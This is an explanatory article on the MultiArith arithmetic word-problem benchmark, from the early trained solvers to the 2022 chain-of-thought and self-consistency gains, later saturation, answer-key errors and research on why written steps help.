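# MultiArith and the chain-of-thought prompting gains of 2022

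## The MultiArith problems and the first attempts to solve them, 2015 to 2021

MultiArith is a set of 600 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren that each take two operations to solve. Two researchers at the University of Illinois compiled it in 2015 to test a program that turned English text into sums. It became widely known in 2022, when two papers reported that large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, solved far more of the problems if they wrote out intermediate steps before answering.

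### What the set contains

Roy and Roth (2016), in *Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems*, a paper they had presented at a conference the year before, took the problems from the worksheet website CommonCoreSheets. They collected 100 problems of each of six types:

- addition followed by subtraction
- subtraction followed by addition
- addition and multiplication
- addition and division
- subtraction and multiplication
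- subtraction and division

No type pairs multiplication with division. Every number in a problem is used in its solution, so a solver never has to decide which to leave out. *Solving Arithmetic Word Problems with Transformers and Preprocessing of Problem Text* (Griffith and Kalita, 2021) reprints one problem in which 16 friends are playing a video game online, seven quit, and each remaining player has 8 lives. The solver must find the total number of lives, which is (16 − 7) × 8 = 72.

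Roy and Roth called the set Commoncore, and some later papers shorten this to CC. Koncel-Kedziorski, Roy and colleagues named it MultiArith in *MAWPS* (2016), which merged six collections of word problems into one repository. To measure how repetitive each collection was, they took every pair of problems and divided the number of words and two-word phrases that appear in both by the number that appear in at least one. MultiArith averaged 9.4 percent, the highest of the six; the others ranged from 5.7 to 7.9. Two MultiArith problems picked at random had the same form of equation 22.1 percent of the time, about as often as if the set had only four or five equally common forms. When a program is trained on part of MultiArith, its training data therefore usually includes problems very similar to those in the rest.

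### Roy and Roth's solver

The program had to turn the text of a problem into an arithmetic expression that uses each number at most once. Roy and Roth thought predicting the whole expression directly was infeasible, so they broke the task into small decisions about pairs of numbers.

They did this with an expression tree, which has the numbers at the tips of its branches and one of the four operations at each fork. Working from the tips down to the root gives the answer. For any two numbers, the program predicts the operation at the fork where their branches first meet.

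But one expression can have several trees. In (3 × 5) + 7 − 8 − 9, the branches of 5 and 8 may meet at a plus or a minus, depending on how one draws the tree. Roy and Roth therefore allow only trees that gather the added terms on one side and the subtracted terms on the other, with a single subtraction joining them, which here gives ((3 × 5) + 7) − (8 + 9). They treat multiplication and division the same way. They prove that the branches of any two numbers in an expression meet at the same operation in every such tree, so each pair has exactly one correct label.

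A classifier trained on solved problems then scores each pair for six possible labels: addition, multiplication, and subtraction or division in either order. It relies on clues that Roy and Roth designed by hand, such as the verb and the unit that go with each number, whether the number is a rate ("each egg costs 2 dollars"), and whether a word like "more" stands nearby. A separate classifier scores how likely each number is to be irrelevant. The score of a candidate expression E combines the two:

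Score(E) = w × (sum of the irrelevance scores of the numbers E leaves out) + (sum, over all pairs of numbers in E, of the score for the operation that joins them)

The weight w comes from tuning on the training problems. On MultiArith, where every number counts, Roy and Roth did without the irrelevance classifier.

The program builds expressions from the bottom up, keeping the 200 best partial candidates at each step. It then takes the highest-scoring expression whose answer is positive and, for "how many" questions, a whole number. In the video-game problem, this rules out (7 − 16) × 8, which is negative, and (16 − 7) ÷ 8, which is not a whole number.

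Roy and Roth's own illustration is a problem about a bookcase, which unlike the MultiArith items includes a number that plays no part in the answer. Gwen puts exactly 9 books on each shelf. She has 2 types of books, and fills 3 shelves with mysteries and 5 with picture books. How many books does she have? The right expression, (3 + 5) × 9 = 72, leaves out the 2 and depends on three pairs:

- 3 and 5 both count shelves, so addition joins them.
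- 3 counts shelves and 9 is a number of books per shelf, so multiplication joins them.
- 5 and 9 stand in the same relation, so multiplication joins them too.

The wrong expression 3 + (5 × 9) = 48 has the same labels for two of these pairs and differs only on 3 and 9, which it joins by addition. Both answers are positive whole numbers, so the constraints rule out neither expression, and the choice depends on the classifier's scores for 3 and 9.

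### A test on unseen combinations

Roy and Roth ran the test in six rounds. In each round they trained the program on five of the problem types and tested it on the sixth, so the training problems never contained the combination of operations that the test required.

The full system solved 45.2 percent of the problems. Without the two constraints, which are simple rules about what a school answer looks like, it solved 29.6 percent, so the constraints accounted for about a third of its success. The classifier alone labelled every pair correctly in 25.8 percent of the problems.

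For comparison, Roy and Roth ran a 2014 system by Nate Kushman and colleagues, which solved 2.3 percent of the MultiArith problems. That system picks a whole equation template from those in its training problems and fills in the numbers. Its low score is mostly due to the test, which withheld the templates it needed from training. On a set of 562 one-step problems, where the same few templates recur, it scored 73.7 percent and Roy and Roth's program scored 73.9 percent.

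The same design makes 45.2 percent a poor baseline for the language models of 2022. Nobody withheld a combination of operations from those models, which learned from enormous amounts of web text and books. That text almost certainly included two-step sums of every type and may have included the worksheets themselves. In other respects, Roy and Roth's program had the easier task. It trained on 500 problems from the same website, while a prompted model typically gets a handful of examples. It also only had to find the expression, since ordinary code did the calculation.

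### Trained solvers, 2016 to 2021

Scores on MultiArith rose quickly after 2015, partly because the solvers improved and partly because the tests became easier.

In 2018 *MathDQN*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Their solver combined two numbers at a time and earned a reward whenever it chose the right operation. It solved 75.5 percent of MultiArith, and nearly 12 percentage points of that came from a handwritten rule about which numbers to combine first (for example, two counts of bags before the number of cans per bag). They compared it with ALGES, a 2015 solver that tries every possible equation tree, and with UnitDep, Roy and Roth's 2017 solver, which succeeded their earlier program and added a check that units fit together.

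It is unclear how these systems divided the problems between training and testing. *The Gap of Semantic Parsing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, reports that all the scores come from three-fold tests, in which each third of the problems serves once as the test set. But it lists Roy and Roth's 2015 program at 45.2 percent, the same as its score in the harder six-round test, so the comparison probably mixes two kinds of test.

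In *Solving Arithmetic Word Problems Automatically Using Transformer and Unambiguous Representations*, Griffith and Kalita (2019) treated the task as translation. They trained small Transformers, the type of neural network also used in large language models, to turn English into a notation that puts each operation after its numbers. The video-game problem becomes "8 16 7 − ×". This notation needs no brackets, which helped their best network score 94.4 percent, compared with 76.7 percent with ordinary notation. Two years later, Griffith and Kalita reached 100 percent after some simple preprocessing, such as deleting very common words.

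| Solver | MultiArith score | Split between training and test |
|---|---|---|
| Kushman and colleagues, 2014 | 2.3% | Six rounds, each on an unseen operation pair |
| Roy and Roth, 2015 | 45.2% | Six rounds, each on an unseen operation pair |
| UnitDep, 2017 | 53.5% | Three folds, according to Zhang and colleagues |
| ALGES, 2015 | 65.0% | Three folds, according to Zhang and colleagues |
| MathDQN, 2018 | 75.5% | Three folds, according to Zhang and colleagues |
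| Griffith and Kalita, 2019 | 94.4% | Random 95% for training, 5% for testing, three runs |
| Griffith and Kalita, 2021 | 100% | Random 95% for training, 5% for testing, three runs |

The last two scores are based on very few problems. Five percent of MultiArith is 30 problems, so three runs give 90 answers, and a score of 94.4 percent means 85 of them were right. A random split also puts all six problem types in the training set. Still, by 2021 a small network trained on most of MultiArith could solve nearly all of the rest.

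Some later comparisons left out this history. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, give the previous best result on MultiArith as 60.5 percent and credit it to Roy and Roth's classifiers. In Roy and Roth's paper, 60.5 is the percentage of number pairs that a cut-down version of the operation classifier labelled correctly, not the percentage of problems solved.

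### Solving problems without the question

Many researchers reported a single score for MAWPS, usually on its 2,373 problems with one unknown, which include those from MultiArith. In *Data-Driven Methods for Solving Algebra Word Problems*, Robaidek, Koncel-Kedziorski and Hajishirzi (2018) got 62.8 percent with a network that chose among known equation templates. By 2021 the best solvers scored near 89 percent, and many researchers regarded simple word problems as solved.

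In *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) doubted that the models were. They trained three solvers in the normal way and then deleted the question from every test problem, leaving only the story. The best solver scored 88.7 percent on MAWPS with the questions and still scored 77.7 percent without them. They also built a solver that had no information about word order, and it scored 77.9 percent on the intact problems.

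To see how, they used another set of problems to look at which words this second solver relied on, and usually it was a single word. Given a story in which John delivers 3 letters at "every" house and visits 8 houses, the solver correctly multiplied. When they changed the story to say that John delivers 24 letters in all and asked for the number of houses, it multiplied again and answered 72.

The 77.7 percent is somewhat less damning than it sounds, because a person who read that there were 16 friends, that 7 quit and that each had 8 lives could also guess the missing question. The stories in these collections are predictable, so a solver can score high without reading closely. Patel and colleagues therefore wrote SVAMP, a set of simple problems made by varying existing ones, for instance by keeping the story and changing the question. The best solvers of the time got fewer than half of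 them right. *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers* (2023) reports that later researchers raised SVAMP scores just by generating more training problems, so part of the weakness may have been a shortage of data.

### Language models and prompts

All these solvers trained on word problems with known solutions, whereas a language model trains on text in general. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage, and it writes longer texts by repeating that step. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its predictions, and researchers measure a model's size by its parameter count. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and Google's PaLM, from 2022, has 540 billion.

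A user gives a model a task by writing a prompt, a text for the model to continue. A zero-shot prompt contains the question and no solved examples, while a few-shot prompt first shows a few solved examples, called exemplars. Neither method changes the model's parameters, but fine-tuning does, by training the model further on examples of the task. *A Systematic Survey of Prompt Engineering in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that even a few good examples can improve results on complex tasks, but that the choice of examples can also change a model's behavior significantly. A few-shot score therefore depends on the particular prompt as well as the model.

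### Written steps before 2022

The idea of having a program write out its working predates the 2022 papers. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a written explanation of the solution, and trained a network to produce the explanation before the answer. It chose the right option 36.4 percent of the time, mostly on problems that took one or two operations. Ordinary text-generating networks trained on the same explanations scored between 20 and 21 percent, about what guessing among five options would give. Those networks also wrote explanations, so writing them was not enough by itself. The more accurate network could also use built-in arithmetic operations as it wrote.

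*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a harder set of 8,500 grade-school problems for which researchers now usually report results alongside those for MultiArith. Even the largest models did poorly on it. Cobbe and colleagues had a model generate many solutions to each problem and trained a second model, a verifier, to pick the one most likely to be correct. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-3 solved 35 percent of GSM8K after fine-tuning, and 55 percent with a verifier added.

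Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) offered an explanation in *Show Your Work* of why written steps might help. A model does a fixed amount of computation before it produces each token, so if it has to answer at once, it does no more work on a hard sum than on an easy one. They let the model write on a "scratchpad" first. To add 29 and 57, it writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. Each written step adds computation, and the model can look back at the intermediate results.

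Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models on sums of up to eight digits. On sums of nine and ten digits, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved steadily as they grew larger. They also tried the scratchpad with few-shot prompting alone. Given four examples, a model with 137 billion parameters evaluated 8.8 percent of a set of polynomials correctly when it answered directly and 20.1 percent when it worked term by term. After fine-tuning on only 374 programming tasks, however, a model predicted the output of human-written programs correctly less often with a scratchpad (5 percent) than without one (10 percent).

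In most of this work, people had to supply worked steps for the model to learn from or copy. But in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) found that zero-shot prompts, which contain no examples, could significantly outperform few-shot prompts on GPT-3. They suggested that in such cases the examples mainly point the model to a task it has already learned, rather than teach it a new one. If so, a well-chosen sentence might work just as well.

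## How MultiArith was almost completely solved, 2022 to 2026

By mid-2022 the largest language models already solved most of MultiArith. Google's PaLM scored 94.7 percent with few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the prompt show the steps to each answer, so it missed about 32 of the 600 problems. Within a year researchers had got models to solve nearly all of these without further training, by having the model answer each question many times and choosing the most common answer.

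### Voting over many answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the first chain-of-thought experiments, the model always chose the most probable token (greedy decoding), so it wrote the same chain of thought (the steps before the answer) each time it was given the same question. A model can also pick tokens at random, choosing more probable ones more often, so that its chain of thought differs somewhat on each run.

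Wang and colleagues used this variation in a method they named self-consistency. They sampled 40 chains for each question, took the final answer from each, and kept the answer that occurred most often. If the m chains end in the answers a₁ to aₘ, the chosen answer is the value of a that maximizes

Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if chain i ends in a, and 0 if it does not. The steps themselves play no part in the vote.

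One of their examples comes from GSM8K. Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. How far does he ride between the stops? PaLM's greedy chain left out the last 15 miles and gave 60 − 20 = 40. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One calculated 60 − 20 − 15, and the other put the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. If five samples gave 25, 40, 25, 35 and 25, the majority vote would be 25.

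Wang and colleagues' explanation is that correct chains all arrive at the same number, while mistaken ones tend to give different numbers. The right answer can therefore win with well under half the votes. If a model is right in only 30 percent of its chains, voting will usually still produce the right answer, provided no single wrong answer is as common. But if half its chains contain the same misreading of the question, voting makes the wrong answer more likely than it would be from a single chain.

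The table shows how voting changed MultiArith scores. The last row uses no exemplars. Instead, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) started the model's answer with "Let's think step by step". Codex is a series of OpenAI models based on GPT-3.

| Model | One greedy chain | Vote over 40 chains |
|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion parameters | 10.7% | 15.0% |
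| LaMDA, 137 billion parameters | 51.8% | 75.7% |
| Codex, older version | 59.5% | 82.7% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 94.7% | 99.3% |
| Codex, newer version | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| PaLM, no exemplars | 66.1% | 89.0% |

Models with middling accuracy gained the most. UL2 was right too rarely for the correct answer to win many votes, and PaLM with exemplars had little left to gain, though its errors fell from about 32 problems to about four. The newer Codex averaged 100.0 percent over ten runs. Wang and colleagues first published the method in March 2022, but these figures are from the paper's March 2023 version. MultiArith was therefore fully solved by March 2023 at the latest.

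Voting also works with other sources of variation, but less well. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the exemplars into 40 different orders, a vote over LaMDA's greedy answers scored 60.9 percent, against 75.7 percent for a vote over 40 sampled chains. Weighting chains by the probability the model assigned them made no difference with PaLM, because right and wrong chains had similar probabilities. Agreement was a better guide, since on GSM8K an answer was more likely to be correct when more chains agreed on it.

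The drawback is that 40 chains take about 40 times as much computation to generate as one. Wang and colleagues suggest that 5 or 10 chains give most of the benefit.

### Searching for a better sentence

Kojima and colleagues had chosen their sentence by hand. It raised the MultiArith score of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, from 17.7 to 78.7 percent. But nobody knew whether a different sentence would do better.

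Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, used a language model to search for an alternative to "Let's think step by step". They first collected chains of thought that InstructGPT had written after that sentence and discarded those with wrong answers. A model then proposed other sentences beginning with "Let's", and they scored each by how probable it made the remaining chains. The highest-scoring sentence was "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure we ..."

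With this sentence, InstructGPT scored 82.0 percent on MultiArith, solving about 20 more of the 600 problems. On GSM8K, the gain was 2.3 percentage points. Some of the improvement may not carry over to new problems, because Zhou and colleagues ran their search on the same group of benchmarks they used to report the results.

Using a better model raised accuracy more than rewording the prompt did. In *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (2023), InstructGPT's successor scored 86.0 percent with the original "Let's think step by step". Zhou and colleagues' search method reached 87.0 percent on the new model, and a more elaborate search reached 92.3 percent, which was still below PaLM's 2022 score with eight exemplars and a single chain.

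### Errors in the answer key

When scores are this high, many of the remaining errors may come from mistakes in the benchmark. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked 15 older benchmarks, including MultiArith, for such mistakes. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected by hand every question for which at least one model's answer differed from the official one. They corrected wrong official answers to sound questions and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

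Three of the 174 MultiArith questions were removed, leaving 171, and the answers to another three were corrected. At least six questions were therefore flawed, but there could be more, because the method misses any question where every model's answer matches an incorrect answer key.

They then tested 24 models, counting different versions and settings separately. Sixteen made no errors on the 171 questions, seven made one, and OpenAI's o3-mini made two, for a total of nine errors in 4,104 answers. The models had made many more errors on the original questions, and Vendrow and colleagues traced 89 percent of those to flaws in the benchmark. By these figures, the average model made between three and four errors on the original 174 questions, a score of about 98 percent, and scored about 99.8 percent on the cleaned ones.

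Codex's perfect score looks odd because some answers in the key are wrong. If three answers in 174 are wrong, about ten in the full 600 should be, and Codex would have had to give all of those wrong answers to score 100 percent. Wang and colleagues may have used a copy of the set with different answers, or Codex may have made the same mistakes as whoever wrote the key. Codex may also have seen some of the problems and their official answers in training.

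Two problems that Kojima and colleagues reprint show how a sensible answer can count as wrong:

- Jerry can carry 8 lunch trays at a time and has to pick up 9 from one table and 7 from another. How many trips will he make? The official answer is 2, since 16 trays make two full loads. InstructGPT treated the tables separately, with two trips for the first and one for the second, and answered 3.
- Kaleb buys 14 boxes of chocolates and gives 5 to his little brother. Each box has 6 pieces. How many pieces does he still have? The official answer is 54, which assumes that he gave away 5 boxes. InstructGPT, this time with exemplars, assumed that he gave away 5 pieces and answered 84 − 5 = 79.

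Kojima and colleagues classed both answers as commonsense mistakes. That is fairly harsh for the tray problem, which doesn't say that Jerry can visit both tables on one trip. In the chocolate problem, the official reading is more natural, but the wording allows the other. A vote would not necessarily help with problems like these, because if most of a model's chains have Jerry clear one table at a time, the winning answer will be 3.

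### A test that no longer ranks models

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates good models from one another. Vendrow and colleagues' results show this for MultiArith. Mistral Small had the worst overall record of the 24 models but made no errors on MultiArith, while o3-mini made two. On 274 cleaned questions from GSM8K, o3-mini made one error and Mistral Small made 19.

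A perfect score on 171 questions does not prove that a model is flawless, because a model that gets 1.7 percent of such questions wrong would still have about a 5 percent chance of making no errors. Vendrow and colleagues caution that small sets like this make it hard to measure reliability with certainty.

Vendrow and colleagues describe a typical life cycle for benchmarks. Researchers introduce a benchmark when models score below 50 percent on it. Once scores reach 90 or 95 percent, researchers blame the remaining errors on the benchmark and move on to something harder. The paper argues that this often happens too early. On GSM8K, for example, bad questions and wrong labels explained only 48 percent of the errors, so the rest were real failures on grade-school arithmetic. This objection applies much less to MultiArith, where hardly any real failures were left.

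Their counts from early 2025 seem to be the latest MultiArith scores for leading models. Researchers kept using the set for a while to study prompting and decoding. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists it among the test sets in a 2024 paper that compared ways of choosing tokens in Google's PaLM-2 models. But AI companies have little reason to report MultiArith scores, and by 2024 some had stopped reporting scores even on the harder GSM8K.

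### What became of "think step by step"

Vendrow and colleagues put "Think step-by-step" in the prompts for ordinary models but not for reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Developers train reasoning models to write out extended working before they answer, even without being told to. OpenAI's guide to prompting o1 recommended leaving the instruction out.

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. They found that chain-of-thought prompting still had large benefits on mathematics and logic, but much smaller ones on other tasks.

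*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three models that answered questions with and without written steps. On GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, steps raised scores by 54 to 68 percentage points. One of the models, Qwen-7B, solved 23.1 percent of GSM8K without steps and 91.1 percent with them. On two multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and school science, no model gained more than 4.6 points. On a set of programming tasks, steps lowered Qwen-7B's score by 28.7 points and raised another model's by 23.2.

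The average gain on GSM8K was 60.6 points, almost the same as the 61 points that Kojima and colleagues got on MultiArith by adding their sentence. But the two experiments measured different things. In 2022 InstructGPT usually answered at once unless something in the prompt led it to write steps, so adding the sentence had roughly the same effect as making it write them. The 2026 experiment compared steps with no steps directly. If a model writes steps anyway, adding the sentence probably gains far less than 60 points, because it can only change how the model writes them.

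### Mathematical testing in 2026

Models have also improved quickly on much harder benchmarks. One is FrontierMath, the research organization Epoch AI's set of extremely difficult math problems with answers that a computer can check. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2 percent to 24 percent, and the best score was 40.7 percent at the end of 2025. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI in general advanced faster than almost everyone had expected over the 18 months to October 2026.

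Mathematicians' use of AI in their research is another measure of what the models can do. In August 2026, 25 percent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4 percent in April, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Six percent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

Saturated benchmarks may still have some use, because models that answer a question correctly can still solve it differently. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tests this idea on past models. The researchers took questions that the three best models from one six-month period had all solved, and kept only the correct solutions. A language model then compared these solutions in pairs for signs of which model was more capable. The researchers used its judgments to predict how well 16 newer models would do on harder questions.

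The predictions had less than a fifth of the error of a baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of the older ones. They were least reliable in mathematics, where the method failed to beat the baseline in three of the five half-years tested. Judges from late 2024 also underestimated the first reasoning models, which worked differently from the models used to calibrate them. The mathematics questions in this study came from exams and competitions far harder than MultiArith, and judges have much less to compare in correct solutions to two-step problems.

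## What the gains showed about reasoning

Prompting some models to write out their steps raised their MultiArith scores by more than 60 percentage points. The scores count only right answers, so they don't show why the steps helped or what kind of ability they brought out. Researchers have tested several explanations since 2022, and some of the early results no longer hold for newer models.

### Useful steps or just more text

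A model that writes out steps also writes more tokens, and each token adds computation. To find out whether the steps or the extra computation mattered, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Google's LaMDA exemplars in five formats. In one format, each exemplar had a row of dots before the answer, one for each character in the problem's equation.

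| What the exemplars showed | MAWPS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 43.2% | 6.5% |
| Dots, then answer | 41.3% | 6.4% |
| Answer, then steps | 43.6% | 6.1% |
| Equation, then answer | 50.1% | 5.4% |
| Steps in words, then answer | 57.9% | 14.3% |

The dots gave LaMDA more computation but did not help. The steps helped only when they came before the answer, which counts against the idea that they merely activate relevant knowledge in the model.

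The MAWPS scores are averages over four sets of problems, and MultiArith accounts for most of the gain. When the prompt included reasoning steps, LaMDA's MultiArith score rose from 7.6 to 44.9 percent, while its scores on the other three sets rose by 3 to 10 points. Wei and colleagues reported results for the prompts that used dots or equations instead of steps only as averages over the four sets, so the effect of those prompts on MultiArith alone is unknown.

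Equations gave about half the benefit of full steps on MAWPS and none on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues think this is because a model can easily derive the equation from a one- or two-step problem, but not from a harder one. In their example, Mike scores 4 points in the first half of a ping-pong game and 25 percent more in the second, for a total of 9. The example is slightly flawed because LaMDA's equation, 4 + 20 × 0.25, doesn't fit the problem but happens to equal 9. LaMDA then miscalculated it as 6.

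Mistakes on MultiArith also suggest that it helps to write down each intermediate result. In one problem, Faye buys 2 country albums and 3 pop albums, each with 6 songs. In Kojima and colleagues' tests, InstructGPT wrote 2 × 6 + 3 × 6 = 24 on one line when given exemplars with steps. With "Let's think step by step", it worked out 12 and 18 separately and got 30. Calculation errors like the 24 made up about a quarter of the 42 wrong answers with exemplars, but 8 percent of a sample of 50 wrong answers without them.

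### Exemplars with bad logic

If the content of the steps matters, exemplars with nonsensical steps should lower accuracy. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one that developed self-consistency, tested this on 800 GSM8K questions in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. One exemplar asks how many chocolates are left if Leah has 32, her sister has 42 and they eat 35. The correct steps are 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. In the invalid version, the sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah, 10 + 35 = 45, and 45 − 6 = 39, where the 6 is unexplained.

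InstructGPT scored 15.4 percent when the examples in its prompt showed no reasoning steps, 48.5 percent when they showed valid steps, and 39.5 percent when they showed invalid ones. Invalid steps therefore produced 81 percent of the score achieved with valid steps, and 73 percent of the gain over no steps.

This need not contradict Wei and colleagues, because the bad logic was only in the exemplars. When InstructGPT got an answer right, its own steps were almost always valid, even after eight exemplars with invalid logic. The steps in the exemplars did have to be relevant to the question. When they used unrelated numbers and stories, the score fell to 11.0 percent, worse than with no steps at all. Wang, Min and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly learned to reason about such problems in training, and that the exemplars mainly showed it what its output should look like.

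### Why writing adds computing power

The fixed computation per token that Nye and colleagues pointed to comes from a transformer's layers, which run one after another. The layers can do many calculations in parallel, but a long chain in which each calculation needs the previous result may not fit into them. When the model writes a result down and reads it back, a result from the last layer becomes input to the first.

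Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. Let f(x) be the token that the model writes after the text x. The text after k written tokens, fᵏ(x), is then given by

f⁰(x) = x and fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x))

where the dot means that the new token is attached to the end. What the model can compute depends on how k grows with the length of the input, n:

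- With no written tokens, it can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input is.
- If k grows like the logarithm of n, it gains little.
- If k grows in proportion to n, it can follow any process that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads the input. Under standard assumptions, some of these are out of reach without written tokens.
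- If k can grow like any fixed power of n, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, if k has no limit.

Dots cannot add power in this way, because a dot is the same whatever the model has calculated, but they do give it more places to calculate in parallel. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a very small transformer on a puzzle that benefits from this. The model had to decide whether any three two-digit codes in a list add up to a multiple of 10 in both columns. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, since 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both make 10. The model can use each dot to check a different pair of codes. It solved every puzzle with dots but did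 poorly without them.

The model learned to use the dots, however, only when its training also included written solutions that split the puzzle into independent parts. It did not learn to use them from solutions in which later steps built on earlier ones, as they usually do in human reasoning. Pfau and colleagues suggest this may be why commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, did not benefit from dots.

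Merrill and Sabharwal's theoretical results have little bearing on MultiArith, because they concern inputs that grow without limit, while every MultiArith problem takes two operations. PaLM solved 42.2 percent of the problems with standard few-shot prompting, so it often managed both operations without writing out the steps. Writing them out probably made the models of 2022 more reliable on two-step problems rather than enabling them to solve such problems for the first time.

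### Newer models can use filler

Wei and colleagues' result with dots does not hold for every later model. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made models answer immediately, with or without meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" between the question and the answer. Without filler, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 46.8 percent of arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. Filler that counted to 100 raised this to 58.7 percent. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, filler raised its score from 45 to 51 percent, and so did repeating the problem five times. GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 did not improve on the arithmetic, and Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 53.2 to 31.8 percent.

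Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, give evidence that models calculate while they process filler, and that filler doesn't work simply by changing how they interpret the prompt. They used linked equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asked for the value of 3da − 79. To get the answer, 164, a model first has to find that da is 81. DeepSeek V3 solved 31 percent of these problems when it answered at once and 61 percent with filler.

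Brauer and colleagues then looked at the network's internal activity while it processed the dots and found intermediate values like the 81. When they copied this activity from one problem into another with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value, the model's answer changed 35 percent of the time. Usually the new answer was just wrong, but in 6 percent of cases it was the answer to the problem they had copied from.

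Still, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6 percent of Greenblatt's competition problems when it could write out its reasoning, compared with 51 percent with filler. So the content of the steps still matters, although extra tokens alone are no longer useless.

### Did only large models benefit?

Wei and colleagues called chain-of-thought reasoning an emergent ability, meaning one that is absent in small models and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from them. They put the threshold at around 100 billion parameters. These are their MultiArith scores:

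| Model | Parameters | Exemplars without steps | Exemplars with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 8.7% | 32.4% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 7.6% | 44.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.2% | 15.8% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 7.3% | 73.7% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 42.2% | 94.7% |

Larger models generally gained more, but on MultiArith the threshold for large gains was well below 100 billion parameters. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM gained 66 points, more than the largest PaLM, and easily beat a LaMDA more than twice its size.

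Wei and colleagues read 45 of this mid-sized PaLM's wrong answers to math problems. Twenty contained a misunderstanding, and 18 left out a step. The largest PaLM got many of these problems right. In one, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the larger one converted the length to 48 inches and answered 8.

Kojima and colleagues' results without exemplars, like the difference between PaLM and LaMDA, suggest that training matters as well as size. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the original GPT-3's MultiArith score from 3.3 to 19.0 percent, an early InstructGPT's from 8.0 to 47.8 percent, and a later one's from 17.7 to 78.7 percent. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the InstructGPT models, but researchers generally assumed that both were as large as GPT-3. If so, training alone increased the prompt's benefit from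 about 16 points to 40, and then to 61. By 2026, Qwen-7B, with about 7 billion parameters, solved 91 percent of the harder GSM8K problems with written steps, so reasoning this way has no fixed minimum size near 100 billion parameters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo raised a separate objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), where they argued that many sudden jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model has to get k things right in a row, and gets each one right with probability p, it succeeds with probability pᵏ, so a steady improvement in p can look like a sudden jump.

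This could well apply to PaLM. If a MultiArith chain requires ten correct decisions in a row, PaLM's scores of 15.8, 73.7 and 94.7 percent would mean that it got 83, 97 and 99.5 percent of individual decisions right, a much less dramatic rise. Three model sizes, each about eight times the last, are also too few to show whether the change was sudden.

But the objection does not explain the benefit of reasoning steps. Wei and colleagues marked answers with and without steps by the same rule, and the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored 7.3 percent without them and 73.7 percent with them.

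### Memorized answers

The models of 2022 may have seen many MultiArith problems in training, since the set had been public for years. Kojima and colleagues acknowledged that developers had published too little about their training data for anyone to check this. They still thought memorization unlikely, because their prompt raised scores in several large models and on tasks other than arithmetic. That is fairly weak evidence, since all these models trained on large amounts of web text and could have memorized the same pages.

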